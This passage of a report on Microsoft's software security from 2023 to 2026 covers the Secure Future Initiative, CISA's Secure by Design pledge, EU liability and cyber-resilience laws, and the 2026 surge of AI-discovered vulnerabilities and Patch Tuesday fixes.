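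The Board quoted the Gates memo and judged that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". Gates's rule had explicitly covered web services, so Microsoft fell short by its own standard. The SDL had survived, with training, tools and regular revisions, but it mainly governed how Microsoft developed software. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan with specific timelines. It also suggested that they consider holding back new cloud features until security had improved substantially, which would have nearly repeated the 2002 halt. Shostack, who had left Microsoft years earlier, called the review a "well-earned rebuke" in *CSRB Report on Microsoft* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

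### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative on 2 November 2023, less than four months after disclosing the Exchange Online intrusion. In Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023), Smith attributed the initiative to the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, an explanation that drew attention away from the company's own mistakes. Petri's *Microsoft Announces New Secure Future Initiative to Counter Evolving Cyberthreats* reports that the first version promised stronger protection for signing keys, mandatory multifactor authentication and quicker fixes for cloud flaws. Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft's systems later that November.

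A month after the Board published its findings, chief executive Satya Nadella sent employees a memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told anyone who had to choose between security and another priority to "Do security", which is almost exactly Gates's rule of 2002. Nadella added that putting security first could mean ending support for old systems, a useful point given how both intruders got in. He also tied part of senior leaders' pay to security, which Gates's memo had not mentioned.

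The new plan was far more detailed than the 2002 memo. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) lists goals under six headings, including identities, networks and response to flaws. Many goals are absolute, such as using phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for all user accounts and keeping all security logs for at least two years. Deputy security chiefs would work with the engineering teams, and senior leaders would review progress every week. But the list gives no deadlines, although the Board had asked for them.

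Nadella asked for a 50 percent cut to one part of his pay for the year, but his total pay still rose by more than $30 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

Microsoft has published four progress reports. The table draws on Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) and *Securing our future* (2026). It also uses two accounts of the April 2025 report, Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) and Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*, and a Portuguese press release from Lift (2026) that appears to describe the November 2025 report.

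| Report | Staffing, in full-time engineers | Selected figures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 34,000 | Security added to performance reviews |
| April 2025 | 34,000 for 11 months | 28 objectives; over 200 new ways of detecting attacks; 180 cloud and AI vulnerabilities addressed |
| November 2025 | 35,000 | Over 50 new detections; over $17 million to encourage responsible reporting of flaws |
| July 2026 | Not given | Over 100 new detections, over 350 in total; phishing-resistant authentication on 99.97% of user and device pairs; 1.4 million unused apps removed; 83% of software build pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources |

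If the April 2025 staffing figure is right, the Secure Future Initiative took about 31,000 work years, more than 20 times Lipner's estimate for the Windows push. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that this was the largest security effort in history, because the company did not halt development as it had in 2002. That is a weak objection to the claim about size, but the difference is real, since Microsoft was hurrying to add AI to its products in 2024.

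Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the other ten had made less progress. High percentages can also hide the cases that matter. For example, if 0.03 percent of half a million user and device pairs lacked strong authentication, that would be 150 pairs, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account.

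Microsoft produced all of these figures itself, and its July summaries mention no outside check. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) relates the work to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but that does not verify the numbers. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Board member Rob Joyce wrote of "significant effort by Microsoft", but this is an informed opinion, not an audit. The Board had recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, check cloud providers' protections every year and publish the results. The Board could not follow up itself, because the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Customers can confirm some product changes, such as the extra logs they now receive and the root causes Microsoft publishes for its CVEs.

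### SharePoint and Entra ID in 2025

In July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released patches on 8 July. The patches were incomplete, and by 18 July attackers were getting around them and breaking in on a large scale. Microsoft began releasing emergency updates two days later. Eye Security, the Dutch company that spotted the attacks, counted more than 400 compromised systems. The victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The attackers also copied cryptographic keys that let them return after owners installed the new updates, so owners had to replace the keys too.

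The initiative's figures mostly describe Microsoft's own accounts, networks and cloud services, so these attacks do not contradict them. But the attacks show that the figures are of little use to customers who still run Microsoft's software on site. None of the published percentages measures whether a patch fully fixes a flaw. An incomplete search for variants had also preceded Conficker.

A flaw in Entra ID, the login system for company accounts, is a fairer test of the initiative because identities come first among its six headings. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch researcher, reported it that July. Microsoft's services used special internal tokens to act on users' behalf, and an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from. With a token from his own test account, Mollema could have posed as an administrator at almost any other organisation. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days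 and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft responded much better than in 2023, but the mistake was similar, and it remained more than a year after the company had set a goal of stronger validation for every identity token.

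## 2023 to 2026: governments press vendors to build secure products

In March 2023, two months before the Exchange Online intrusion began, the Biden administration proposed making software vendors pay for some of the harm caused by flaws in their products. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) repeats much of Anderson's diagnosis from 2001. It argues that the market often rewards vendors who ship vulnerable products, and that vendors use contracts to disclaim all liability. Microsoft had adopted the SDL voluntarily and had no obligation to maintain its standards. The administration wanted the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

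The White House planned to work with Congress on a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set a higher standard of care for software in certain high-risk uses. Companies that developed their software securely would get a "safe harbor", meaning protection from lawsuits, based on good practice such as NIST's framework. Liability would not fall on users or on the developers of open-source components that companies built into their products. The White House accepted that even the best security programme can't prevent every vulnerability, so a vendor would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

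In *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he had advocated vendor liability since at least 2003. He called the strategy smart but warned that the details of implementation are always the hard parts. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the government's first step was to plan a legal symposium on how closely software resembles the things other liability laws cover. Congress passed no vendor liability law for software before Biden left office.

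### CISA's guidance and pledge

CISA had no power to fine software companies for insecure products, so it tried persuasion. Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy* quotes its director, Jen Easterly, as saying in early 2023 that accepting a monthly Patch Tuesday as normal showed a "willingness to operate dangerously at the accident boundary". Easterly was objecting to the stream of flaws that Microsoft had introduced the schedule to help customers handle.

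In April CISA launched its Secure by Design campaign and published guidance with partner agencies in several countries. The guidance's three principles are that vendors should take ownership of their customers' security, be radically transparent about flaws, and have senior executives lead the work. Vendors had often shipped products with loose settings and a "hardening guide" that explained how to lock them down. CISA wanted vendors to ship products locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explained the risks of relaxing each setting. Microsoft had largely taken this approach with Windows Server 2003. CISA also thought customers should not have to pay extra for basic security features. The State Department had paid extra for the logs that exposed the Exchange Online intrusion.

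In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge, CISA announced. They included Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division. Each promised to show measurable progress within a year towards seven goals, which The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists:

- more use of multifactor authentication
- no default passwords
- the elimination of entire categories of vulnerability
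- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy on how outsiders can report flaws
- fuller public records of vulnerabilities
- better information for customers about intrusions

The pledge was voluntary. Jack Cable, who worked on it at CISA, told The Record that nobody expected companies to transform everything overnight, but that the pledge was helping them make incremental improvements faster. CISA would not remove companies from its list for falling behind. It collected the companies' reports on a web page, where it also stated that it endorsed none of them.

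After six months, signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements. Amazon reported that its cloud customers had turned on multifactor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024, but it did not say how many such accounts existed in total. It had also announced in 2023, before the pledge, that it would start requiring this protection. The pledge may have sped up such work, but the companies' reports can't show by how much.

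Signing did not guarantee safe products either. In January 2025 Ivanti, one of the original signatories, disclosed that attackers were exploiting a stack buffer overflow in its remote-access software. Microsoft had introduced GS more than 20 years earlier to counter this kind of mistake.

### Measuring progress on default passwords

A default password is one that a manufacturer sets on every unit, such as "admin". In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. Manufacturers can fix this cheaply by printing a different random password on each device or making the owner choose one during setup.

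Suppose a company sells ten models of router, all with the password "admin". Two million are in use, and it sells another 500,000 a year. In its first year after signing, it gives four models random passwords. It can truthfully report that it has removed default passwords from 40 percent of its models. But if those four models account for a tenth of sales, only 50,000 of the routers sold that year have random passwords. If nobody throws out an old router, 2.5 million are now in use, and 98 percent of them left the factory with "admin" as their password.

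Only the second figure matters to an attacker. To improve it quickly, the company would have to send an update that makes existing owners choose a new password, which would mean more support calls and some angry customers. The pledge let companies choose which measure to report. The United Kingdom took a simpler approach with a law that banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and set fines for manufacturers that ignored the ban. The law took effect nine days before CISA announced the pledge.

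### The campaign after the change of government

On 21 April 2025, three months after Donald Trump returned to office, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led Secure by Design, announced that they were leaving CISA. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had accepted the administration's deferred-resignation offer. Some companies had been urging CISA to scale the campaign back, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025). Bridget Bean, the agency's acting director, told MeriTalk that its approaches would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles.

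The pledge stayed open, but new signatures fell from about 21 a month to between four and five. About 300 companies had signed by the time Lord and Zabierek left, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) counts 367 in July 2026. Some slowdown was likely anyway, since the keenest companies sign first. Bright Defense suggests that buyers use the list as a starting point when they check a supplier, but it is a weak one, because a company that signed in 2024 and did nothing would still be on it. With the government-wide attestation requirement also gone since January 2026, American policy on secure development depends mostly on what individual agencies and private customers choose to demand.

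### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safety flaws were an obvious target for the pledge's third goal, eliminating entire categories of vulnerability, because they made up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year. From 2022 the National Security Agency, CISA and the White House urged vendors to move away from C and C++. In October 2024, in another voluntary request, CISA and the FBI asked vendors with existing products in such languages to publish a plan for dealing with memory-safety flaws by 1 January 2026.

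Rust, the best-known alternative for low-level software, prevents these flaws in two ways. A Rust program checks the length of each buffer before writing to it. If someone sends a 72-byte username to a mail server with a 64-byte buffer, the server stops with an error before it writes the 65th byte. An attacker may still be able to crash the server, but can't take it over this way. The Rust compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and rejects any program that might use memory after releasing it. Programmers can bypass these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for jobs such as controlling hardware directly.

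Google has the best evidence that adopting memory-safe languages works. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. Google then began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, and by 2024 the share was 24 percent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

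Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. Google had found one such flaw in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if they find four more, Rust will have one flaw per million lines, still about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

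The one flaw was a buffer overflow in "unsafe" code that reads an image format. Google caught it before any public release. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory allocator, which has its own defences against overflows, would have made the flaw unexploitable. This supports the SDL's practice of adding mitigations even to carefully written code.

Google also found that its developers withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust code spent 25 percent less time in review. If other companies have the same experience, security and fast development conflict less than Anderson's account of the software market suggests. But Google's programmers may be unusually good at learning a new language, and a small company with a million lines of working C has much less to gain from Rust in the first few years.

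Google left most of Android's old C and C++ code alone because it expected the flaws in old code to gradually run out. The OpenBSD study supports this but found that it takes years, and WannaCry exploited code written for a 1980s operating system. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent logic errors, such as Exchange Online's acceptance of tokens signed with the wrong key.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

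In October 2024, the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets mandatory security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. The Act excludes products that have their own safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices, and products made exclusively for national security. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that small companies are not exempt.

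Online services are harder to classify. The Act covers a manufacturer's remote service if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, but software that people use only through a browser is not a product under the Act. An email service might therefore be covered when it supports the vendor's phone app but not when someone opens it in a browser. Cloud providers have security duties under a separate EU law.

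Most of the Act's essential requirements resemble parts of the SDL. From 11 December 2027 a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must ship the product with secure default settings, limit its attack surface and include mitigations. It must also assess the product's risks, keep a software bill of materials, test regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The European Union (2024) requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

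A product that fails the requirements can't legally be sold in the EU, and national authorities can order it off the market. This restores something like the Final Security Review's power to stop a release, which NIST's framework lacks. But manufacturers assess most products themselves. Operating systems and browsers are in a stricter category, though their manufacturers can still do their own assessments if they follow an approved European standard. Firewalls need an outside assessor. The main duties don't apply to products already on the market by the deadline unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so old software will stay under weaker rules for years.

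The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and do cover older products. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that companies had until then disclosed vulnerabilities mainly voluntarily. Manufacturers now have to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* says they need not report a flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds if nobody is exploiting it. The deadlines in the table come from Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

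| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The same |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The same |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer sends each report through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users. If these rules had applied to the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, and Microsoft had become aware of them on the 18th, it would have had to send a first warning by the 19th. Microsoft released its first emergency updates on the 20th, so the authorities would have had about a day's notice before the updates. The reporting duty should make more difference when a vendor knows of attacks but needs weeks to produce a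 fix.

In those cases, the platform will hold details of flaws that nobody can yet patch. Dozens of security specialists warned the EU in 2023 that spies or criminals might steal such reports, or that governments might use them for hacking. One of Microsoft's partners had already leaked advance details of a patch. In exceptional circumstances, national teams may delay passing a report to other countries, and the European Commission set out the grounds for delay in December 2025. Fewer people then see the report, but the first team still receives it, and ENISA usually does too.

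A company that breaks the main rules or fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €200 billion in sales, the maximum is €5 billion, far more than the $100 million Gates said Microsoft had spent on the Windows push. The smallest companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and foundations that support open-source projects are exempt from fines for any breach.

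### The Product Liability Directive

Fines go to governments, but a second EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for victims. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software, including cloud services and AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless.

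Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) summarizes the main articles. A court must consider cybersecurity when it decides whether a product is defective. The vendor can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, and it can't reduce its liability on the grounds that a criminal exploited the flaw. People can claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data unless they used the data for their work. If a vendor refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

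Only natural persons can claim, which excludes most victims of past worms. If a worm like WannaCry wiped a family's photographs and a hospital's appointment system, the family might have a claim, but the hospital would not. The family's claim would be weak if a patch had been available for two months and the family had not installed it, because the vendor does not control what owners install.

Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction to the official text applies the directive to products that reach the market after 8 December, which includes those first sold on the 9th. In June only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day (2026). Germany published its finished law on 27 October. A day later, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability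 Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage. The old directive will still cover products sold before the change, so courts will apply both for about ten years.

The EU had also planned a separate AI liability law, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive it. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability, but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

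### The dispute over liability

The universities that spent millions of dollars cleaning up after Blaster had little hope of recovering any of it from Microsoft. Supporters of vendor liability think this is unfair. They also think it is wasteful, because one vendor can remove a flaw more cheaply than thousands of customers can defend against it. A Green member of the European Parliament compared software with other goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." A vendor that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it even when buyers can't tell good code from bad.

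Opponents reply that insecure software, unlike a charger, causes harm only when somebody attacks it. A reader of Schneier's post asked what responsibility a carmaker has when a thief steals a car. The comparison is a reasonable argument against holding vendors liable for every break-in, but it is less convincing when the vendor has made an obvious mistake. Using a default password is roughly like giving every car the same key, and few people would excuse a carmaker that did that.

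It is much harder to say what a careful vendor should have done about Blaster. The missing length check would have taken almost no work to add, but Microsoft's reviewers missed it even though they looked for such mistakes throughout the 2002 push. Under the American proposal, Microsoft could have argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, at least with Windows Server 2003. The European directive makes that argument largely irrelevant, but it leaves courts to decide how much security people are entitled to expect from a product when every large program has flaws. Until courts rule on some cases, vendors and insurers can only guess how much liability will cost.

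A safe harbor would make the cost more predictable by protecting companies that follow a list of practices. As with attestation, a company could follow them badly and still qualify, so it would have reason to spend money on documents a court accepts instead of on finding flaws. A better safe harbor would depend on things an outsider can test, such as whether the product has default passwords, how quickly the vendor fixes exploited flaws, and how much new code is in a memory-safe language.

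Compliance also costs small companies more in proportion to their income, because a risk assessment takes about as much work for a product with 100 customers as for one with a million. This may drive some of them out of the market and strengthen the dominance of large vendors, which was the concern behind the monoculture argument. The White House hoped liability would have the opposite effect, by stopping careless rivals from undercutting small companies that invest in security. Neither side has much evidence yet.

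American and European legislators tried to keep responsibility for open-source software from falling on volunteers. The American proposal, the Cyber Resilience Act and the directive all make a company responsible for the open-source components it builds into a commercial product. The company might pay the volunteers to improve a component, but the rules also allow it to send them long questionnaires and demand quick fixes, which is cheaper.

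Liability may also discourage the candour that helps engineers learn from mistakes. In his post-mortem on the flaw that Conficker later exploited, Howard admitted that Microsoft's fuzzing should have found it. A claimant's lawyer could use such a document as evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and government authorities as well as from the vendor being sued, with some protection for trade secrets. Victims need this evidence because they can't see for themselves how a vendor built its product. But the SDL improved partly because engineers wrote down what they had missed, and a vendor's lawyers may now advise them to write down less.

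## 2026: AI-discovered flaws and monthly updates of a thousand fixes

On 8 September 2026, three days before the EU's reporting duties began, Microsoft released fixes for 974 vulnerabilities, up from 86 in September 2025. The October release was larger still, with more fixes than Microsoft had issued in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). The monthly figures below come from ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, which took them from the security news site BleepingComputer.

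| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| February | 63 | 59 |
| March | 57 | 83 |
| April | 126 | 165 |
| May | 78 | 137 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

The 2026 figures add up to 5,425, although ITHome gives a total of 5,155. Either total is more than four times the 1,111 for the same months of 2025, and nearly all the increase came after June.

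Other outlets give different totals for the same months, mainly because of Edge, Microsoft's browser, but the differences are far too small to explain a tenfold rise. Microsoft's *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 622 CVEs, including 46 in Edge. The other 576 are close to the 569 in Tenable's *Microsoft's July 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 569 CVEs* (2026) and the 570 in many news reports. For November, Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, gives 1,093, which is 1,235 minus 142 Edge flaws. Some people also leave out flaws in online services, where customers have nothing to install. BleepingComputer counts only what Microsoft releases on Patch Tuesday, so its November figure omits 108 flaws that Microsoft fixed earlier that month.

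October's 1,411 fixes are the most in any month so far. November's 1,235, which Infosecurity Magazine (2026) called a new record, are the most only for a November.

### How AI models find and confirm flaws

Microsoft had prepared customers for larger updates. In May, Tom Gallagher, a vice president at its response centre, wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that reports of flaws had been rising for years and that no single AI model was responsible. He added that Microsoft's own staff had found a greater share of May's flaws than in earlier months, many of them with AI. On 9 July, five days before the first release with more than 500 fixes, executive vice president Pavan Davuluri told Windows customers to expect more fixes in each update. In *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), he called the increase evidence that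 defenders were getting better.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the company's main system, MDASH, which divides the search among more than 100 specialised AI agents:

1. The system reads the code and its past changes to work out which parts an attacker can reach.
2. Some agents look for possible flaws and give reasons for each one.
3. Other agents argue for and against each finding. They use different models, since one model may catch another's mistake.
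4. The system merges duplicates.
5. Where it can, the system builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it.

Engineers receive the findings that survive. Models also suggest fixes, look for related mistakes elsewhere and choose which tests to run, but Davuluri wrote that people still review the code.

The system can find flaws that can't be seen in any single piece of code. One flaw involved six source files, and the best clue to it was that another part of Windows did the same job correctly. Microsoft's older static analysis tools could miss subtle mistakes, such as the one behind Conficker.

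Microsoft tested MDASH on a private program with 21 planted flaws, and it found them all with no false alarms. On old versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components, it found 96 percent of the 28 flaws Microsoft had since confirmed in one and all seven in the other. However, Microsoft had designed MDASH's agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have made the old flaws easier to find. Microsoft cautions that the result does not predict how many future flaws the system will catch.

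The best-known effort outside Microsoft is Project Glasswing, which the AI developer Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, so that the companies could fix their products before such a model became widely available. Computer Weekly's *A tsunami of flaws* (2026) names Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon's cloud division among the members. Mozilla used the model on Firefox 150 before the browser's release and found 271 vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

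Glasswing had little to do with Microsoft's large April release, though some commentators immediately linked the two. The project was days old, and the security company VulnCheck could trace just one published vulnerability directly to it. Its effect on the later releases is harder to judge. Davuluri wrote that MDASH uses leading models from other companies, but he did not name them or say how many flaws each had found.

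### Pressure on the monthly schedule

Several vendors began releasing updates more often. Oracle, which had released them quarterly since 2005, switched to monthly. In July Adobe moved to the second and fourth Tuesdays of each month. Mozilla went from monthly security updates to weekly ones for part of the spring, and by December was releasing new versions about every two weeks. NIST, which adds analysis to the public list of CVEs, could not keep up and now gives priority to flaws that attackers are exploiting and to software that matters most to the government.

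Microsoft kept its monthly schedule and its bug bar, although Gallagher warned customers to expect more out-of-band updates. Under the interval model in the Patch Tuesday discussion, so many more flaws would justify much more frequent rounds of updates, but only if the flaws that Microsoft's own agents find are as urgent as the rest.

The danger rises once the patch is out, because AI models can also compare the old and new files. Jeremy Chapman, a Microsoft director, told customers that waiting a couple of weeks gave attackers "ample time". Help Net Security reported that Microsoft recommends an installation deadline of zero or one day after the short deferral, and a grace period of at most two days. If these periods run one after another, every computer should have the update in about five days.

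Microsoft's April release put some Windows servers into a restart loop, and Microsoft corrected it five days later, on 19 April. A company that followed the new advice could have installed the faulty version on all its servers by then. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026) reports that Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told customers in August that there was "no need to rush". Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) advises companies to test updates on less important machines first.

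Microsoft fixed July's 416 Windows flaws through a single cumulative update for each version. A reader of Krebs on Security (2026) pointed out that administrators therefore have about as many packages to test as before, but each one changes more code and so is more likely to break something. According to Davuluri, Microsoft can partly address this by reversing one faulty change while leaving the rest of the update in place. This restores some of the choice customers lost when Windows updates became cumulative.

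AI-written fixes could make the problem worse if nobody checks them. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password asked several language models to patch complex, newly disclosed vulnerabilities. More than half the time, the patch failed to remove the flaw, added a new weakness or did both. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, reported excellent results when people tested the suggestions and asked for improvements, so the 1Password result is mainly a warning against accepting a model's first attempt.

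One of the Windows flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 existed because Microsoft had not fully fixed an earlier flaw, as Satnam Narang of Tenable noted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026).

### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers have exploited very few of the new flaws. From July to November, Microsoft fixed about 4,700 vulnerabilities and knew of attacks on only seven of them when it released the updates. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. By October 2026, it had added 26 Microsoft entries that year, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws. In November the catalogue had 217 new entries from all vendors, compared with about 95,000 new CVEs.

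These numbers support Reguly's advice to install the fixes for the 26 catalogued flaws first. But the catalogue leaves out undetected attacks, and exploitation has also increased. Help Net Security's December forecast puts the rise in exploits at 70 percent over 2025, compared with 114 percent for CVEs, though it does not explain how exploits were counted. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers, told Help Net Security in October that discovery was growing faster than exploitation. In September he had written that there was no matching spike in attacks "yet" (quoted in CyberScoop, 2026).

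Companies need to predict which flaws attackers will use next, and Microsoft's Exploitability Index is less reliable for this than it was. Narang told Krebs on Security (2026) that the index is "centered around humans, not AI tools". He cited a test by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview produced working demonstrations for 13 of 14 known flaws that Microsoft had rated "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. The test exposes a weakness in the index, which is meant to estimate how likely a working exploit is, though the sample was small and a laboratory demonstration isn't an attack.

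Microsoft also made mistakes unrelated to AI. It first rated exploitation of a SharePoint flaw "less likely" when attackers were already exploiting it. It also listed the maturity of exploits for another SharePoint flaw as unknown, although researchers had demonstrated one at a hacking contest. In *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), the Zero Day Initiative complained that "we literally handed them a working exploit".

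In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning that defenders had a "limited window", perhaps only months, to prepare for attackers with advanced AI. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that they asked organisations to replace or upgrade vulnerable old systems, governments to pay for cyber defence, and AI companies to fund training and give defenders responsible access to their models. Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, so they would profit if people took the advice. The signatories also proposed measuring how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work, which is better than counting fixes.

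### Thousands of flaws that the SDL missed

Gallagher wrote that AI was finding flaws in code Microsoft had "already studied closely", and that most were of well-understood kinds. The SDL's training, banned functions and scanners were supposed to catch such flaws. Microsoft published a list of 16 flaws that MDASH had helped find in Windows' networking and login code. At least nine are memory-safety flaws, and two of those are stack buffer overflows, which had almost disappeared from Microsoft's fixes by 2018.

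Some of the flaws are also serious. According to Childs, the October release fixed 55 that a worm could exploit without a password or any user action, whereas Blaster needed only one such flaw to spread. The share of flaws Microsoft rates "critical" has stayed at roughly 5 to 12 percent, much as before, so AI is finding more than trivial mistakes. But about half of November's flaws only give more privileges to an attacker who already has some access to the machine.

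The totals show that at least several thousand flaws had survived Microsoft's reviews, and that the flaws addressed in its 2004 and 2005 bulletins were a tiny part of the total. They do not show that Microsoft's code got worse in 2026, because the methods of finding flaws changed much more than the code did.

We still can't tell how many flaws there would have been without the SDL. Other companies' methods had also left many flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271, and Google released more than 900 security fixes in June.

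The age of the flawed code would help explain what went wrong. A flaw from 1999 would mean Microsoft failed to clean up old code, while one from 2012 would mean the flaw got past the SDL when the code was written. Microsoft's release notes do not date the code, and there is little other evidence. Help Net Security reports that many of the flaws Mythos found in software generally had gone unnoticed for 10 to 15 years. An AI-discovered flaw in Linux dated from 2017.

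Microsoft's July figures list 82 flaws in Office and 82 in Office 2016, and the month's total adds up only if these are the same 82. Unless Microsoft repeated the figure for the whole product family, every Office flaw it fixed that month was already in Office 2016, which it released in 2015. Those flaws would be about a decade old or older, but the figures do not show whether they predate the SDL.

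If these ages are typical, thousands of flaws did limited harm for years because they were hard to find. The SDL deserves some of the credit, since its tools removed many flaws that were easy to find and its mitigations made others less useful to attackers. But software that relies on its flaws being hard to find becomes less secure as searching gets easier, even if nobody adds new flaws.

### Whether the supply will run out

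Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, expects the monthly number of fixes to keep rising as AI models improve and then to fall as they run out of vulnerabilities to find. He does not claim to know how high the peak will be or when it will come. He considers the surge a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, but adds that customers now have to patch immediately. Frank Rietta, a reader, disagreed, partly because few organisations can do that. In his experience, even a week is very fast for a development team.

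Others expect the increase to continue. In June, Narang told Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday* (2026) that he expects the norm to "continue upward across the board", and Gallagher thought a slowdown unlikely in the near term. Both were talking mainly about the next months or years, so even if they are right, Schneier could still be right later. The fall from 1,411 fixes in October to 1,235 in November is too small to show whether the increase is ending.

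The disagreement depends on how many new flaws developers add and how much the tools improve, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Microsoft's products contain 20,000 flaws and people find 0.5 percent of them, or 100, each month. Better tools raise the share to 5 percent, or 1,000 a month. If every fix works and developers add no new flaws, 54 percent of the flaws remain after a year and discoveries fall to about 540 a month. If developers add 500 flaws a month, discoveries are still about 770 a month after a year and never fall below 500. A stronger model that finds 10 percent a month would start another surge.

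Some evidence suggests that today's tools are working through a limited supply of flaws. Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* (2026) notes that Microsoft rarely used to credit more than half a dozen finders for one flaw, but that at least four of July's flaws had ten or more. If many people independently find the same flaws, there are probably not vast numbers of others equally easy to find. But people who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, and any that those models miss would not show up in the overlap. Sophos declines to guess whether the clean-up will ever finish.

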